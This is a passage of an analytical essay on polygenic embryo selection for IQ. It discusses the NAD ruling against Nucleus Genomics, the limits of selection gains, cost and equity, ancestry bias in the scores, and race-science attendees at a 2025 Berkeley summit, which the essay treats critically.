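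The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, ruled on 11 September that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It also objected to claims about disease risk, height and eye colour, as The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports. Nucleus is appealing. The ruling and the 7-point average could both be right, because a score can help on average and still pick the wrong embryo in most families.

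### A genetic upper class, or a supply of geniuses

A gain of 7 IQ points would move an otherwise average child to about the 68th percentile. That is a real advantage, and the wealthy parents who could buy it can already buy tutors and houses near good schools. D'Agostino (2026) is right in *Optimized Offspring* that some families already pay for a potential genetic advantage that others cannot afford. But selected children would not become a caste, because the two groups would overlap greatly in intelligence and many unselected children would be cleverer than selected ones.

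The gap could grow if families kept selecting. On average, children of two selected parents inherit the whole advantage, and their parents can select again. Children with only one selected parent inherit half, so a genetic upper class would have to keep marrying within itself. At 7 points a generation, it would take five generations, or roughly 150 years, to move 35 points ahead, assuming the scores kept working equally well.

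By the same arithmetic, one round of embryo selection would fall far short of producing a supergenius. Benson-Tilsen's target IQ of about 205 is 105 points above the mean. Average parents who chose the best of ten embryos would gain 7 points, or fewer than 15 with a score that captured every genetic influence on IQ. Even with that score, gaining all 105 points in a single round would take about 10²⁸ embryos, far more than the number of stars in the observable universe.

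A smaller average gain would still produce some more very able people. About 3 in 100,000 people have an IQ of at least 160, if the bell curve holds that far out. If every American IVF patient chose from ten embryos and this raised the babies' average IQ by 7 points, the number at that level among the 96,000 babies born through IVF each year would rise from about 3 to about 20. The total among all American babies born each year would rise from roughly 117 to 134. Two decades later, this might yield a few more alignment researchers, but nothing like the large teams beyond von Neumann's level that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

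Supporters of the enhancement-first proposal mostly know this, which is why they want to edit genes or combine several rounds of selection before anyone starts a pregnancy. If they succeed, the inequality will be much more serious, because any method strong enough to produce an IQ of 205 could also create an upper class if only a few families can get it. In a May 2025 editorial described by Undark, leaders of three gene and cell therapy organisations warned that enhancement for a privileged few could start a new branch of human evolution. That fear is reasonable when applied to the methods Benson-Tilsen wants, but absurd when applied to what Nucleus sells.

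### Cheaper tests and free ones

Proponents answer that new technologies are usually expensive at first. The falling price of reading a genome impressed Sadeghi in college. The first one, finished in 2003, cost $3 billion, and in 2019 the price was about $1,000. Bootstrap Bio promised on its website to make genetic technology as ordinary as eyeglasses and asked why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for people already born routinely cost millions.

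DNA tests may well keep getting cheaper, though Nucleus charged about the same in late 2026 as it had at its launch. The price of IVF has not fallen as the price of sequencing has, because it covers surgery, drugs and skilled staff. In 2025 Nucleus released the weights of nine disease models for outsiders to use (Nucleus Genomics, *Genomics Goes Public*, 2025), but a free model is of no use to a couple who cannot afford IVF.

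A government could pay for both, as Israel does for some families and as Benson-Tilsen's voucher would do for everyone. Giving the $6,000 test to every American couple who already use IVF would cost about $580 million a year. Extending it to all 3.7 million annual American births would cost about $22 billion for the tests and at least $55 billion more for one cycle of IVF each. A rich country could afford that, but it would be a lot to spend on a few IQ points, and women would still have to undergo an invasive procedure that carries some health risk.

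Equal spending would not bring equal benefits either. *Questions and answers on our paper* says that scores for height and IQ work considerably worse in non-European populations, because most participants in the underlying studies have European ancestry. Nucleus's own test used siblings of European ancestry. A couple from Lagos could pay the same price as a couple from London and get a worse prediction. Larger studies of other populations would reduce this difference, and a government that wanted fair access would have to fund these as well as vouchers.

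Malcolm Collins, one of Bootstrap Bio's early investors, accepts inequality, telling Mother Jones that the future would be "dramatically less equitable, but dramatically better for the poor". He compared this with the present-day United States, where the poorest people have mobile phones and refrigerators and no longer die of cholera. The argument is fair for medicines that clever people might invent, but weaker for advantages that people use to compete with each other. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold when the neighbours own a better one, but a child applying for a limited number of university places is worse off if the other applicants have become cleverer.

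One objection on the Effective Altruism Forum was about value for money. The reader who recommended reducing lead exposure put the cost at less than a dollar per IQ point, whereas by Nucleus's own figures, parents with five embryos pay about $1,100 per point, excluding IVF. Removing lead will not produce the exceptional people Benson-Tilsen wants, and embryo selection at present prices will not produce many of them. Anyone whose main concern is unequal access to intelligence should start with reducing lead exposure.

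### The meeting at Lighthaven

The complaint about bad company is mainly about the Reproductive Frontiers Summit, which Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project held in June 2025. About 100 people met for three days at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that is a sort of home base for the rationalists. Benson-Tilsen told Undark that one aim was to get investors talking to companies and scientists talking to entrepreneurs, while interested parents learned about the science.

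Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded Nucleostream, showed a slide stating that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". He argued that nearly all couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease could avoid doing so by choosing among their embryos. He said that "99 percent of people, at least in this room" wanted something like a smarter baby. He also suggested going abroad to implant edited embryos, and thought a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. The three organisations that wrote the May editorial estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

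Several participants told Undark that the audience included a blogger known as Cremieux Recueil, whom the magazine calls a race science enthusiast. Race science is the attempt to show that races differ in traits like intelligence for genetic reasons. Benson-Tilsen could not confirm or deny this attendance, but the organisers had told everyone not to reveal who took part, so his answer is weak evidence of embarrassment. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded Genomic Prediction and resigned from a leadership post at Michigan State University in 2020 amid controversy, also spoke at the meeting. He predicted that historians would highlight it when they studied the time "when humans seized control of their own evolution".

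### What the guest list proves

The blogger's presence in an audience of 100 does not show what the other 99 people believe, or that the conference endorsed the blogger. It also doesn't affect how well a polygenic score works or whether a couple may use one. Like Bostrom's old email, it is weak evidence of whether the enhancement-first proposal needs any assumption about race.

People who believe that intelligence is mostly genetic and extremely important will naturally be curious about embryo selection, and some of them will also hold racist theories. But organisers can control who gets in. If they knew what the blogger writes and welcomed the blogger anyway, that suggests they did not think race science mattered very much. The secrecy rule makes it hard to find out whether they gave such people a platform or whether anyone present argued with them, and organisers who choose such a rule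 should expect outsiders to be suspicious.

Proponents also have a good scientific reason to keep their distance. Embryo selection compares siblings, who share the same parents and ancestry, so a score that ranks siblings correctly is not evidence that genes explain differences between races. Some scores predict well in the general population partly because they reflect people's ancestry or the environment their parents provided, so they are less accurate within families. Comparing the average scores of different populations is therefore a particularly bad way to learn about their intelligence. Companies could explain this on their websites.

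On the Effective Altruism Forum, huw wanted the movement's leaders to condemn eugenics in every form. That would be hard to do clearly, because some definitions of eugenics include testing for Tay-Sachs disease. A condemnation of race science would be easier to write and much easier to understand.

A person's associations are also more worrying when that person makes decisions for others. Mother Jones reports that Elon Musk has endorsed statements suggesting that students from predominantly Black universities have IQs near "borderline intellectual impairment" and should not become pilots. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that he has been a client of Orchid. As a customer, he can apply his opinions only to his own embryos, but someone with the same opinions who allocated free places or picked researchers for enhancement could apply them to every applicant.

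The people likely to be left out have had little say so far. In his talk at Lighthaven, Berry showed a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But Undark notes that in 16 of those countries a majority also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A Dutch group reviewed ten years of studies of public views on editing embryos and found participants tended to be highly educated and were predominantly white.
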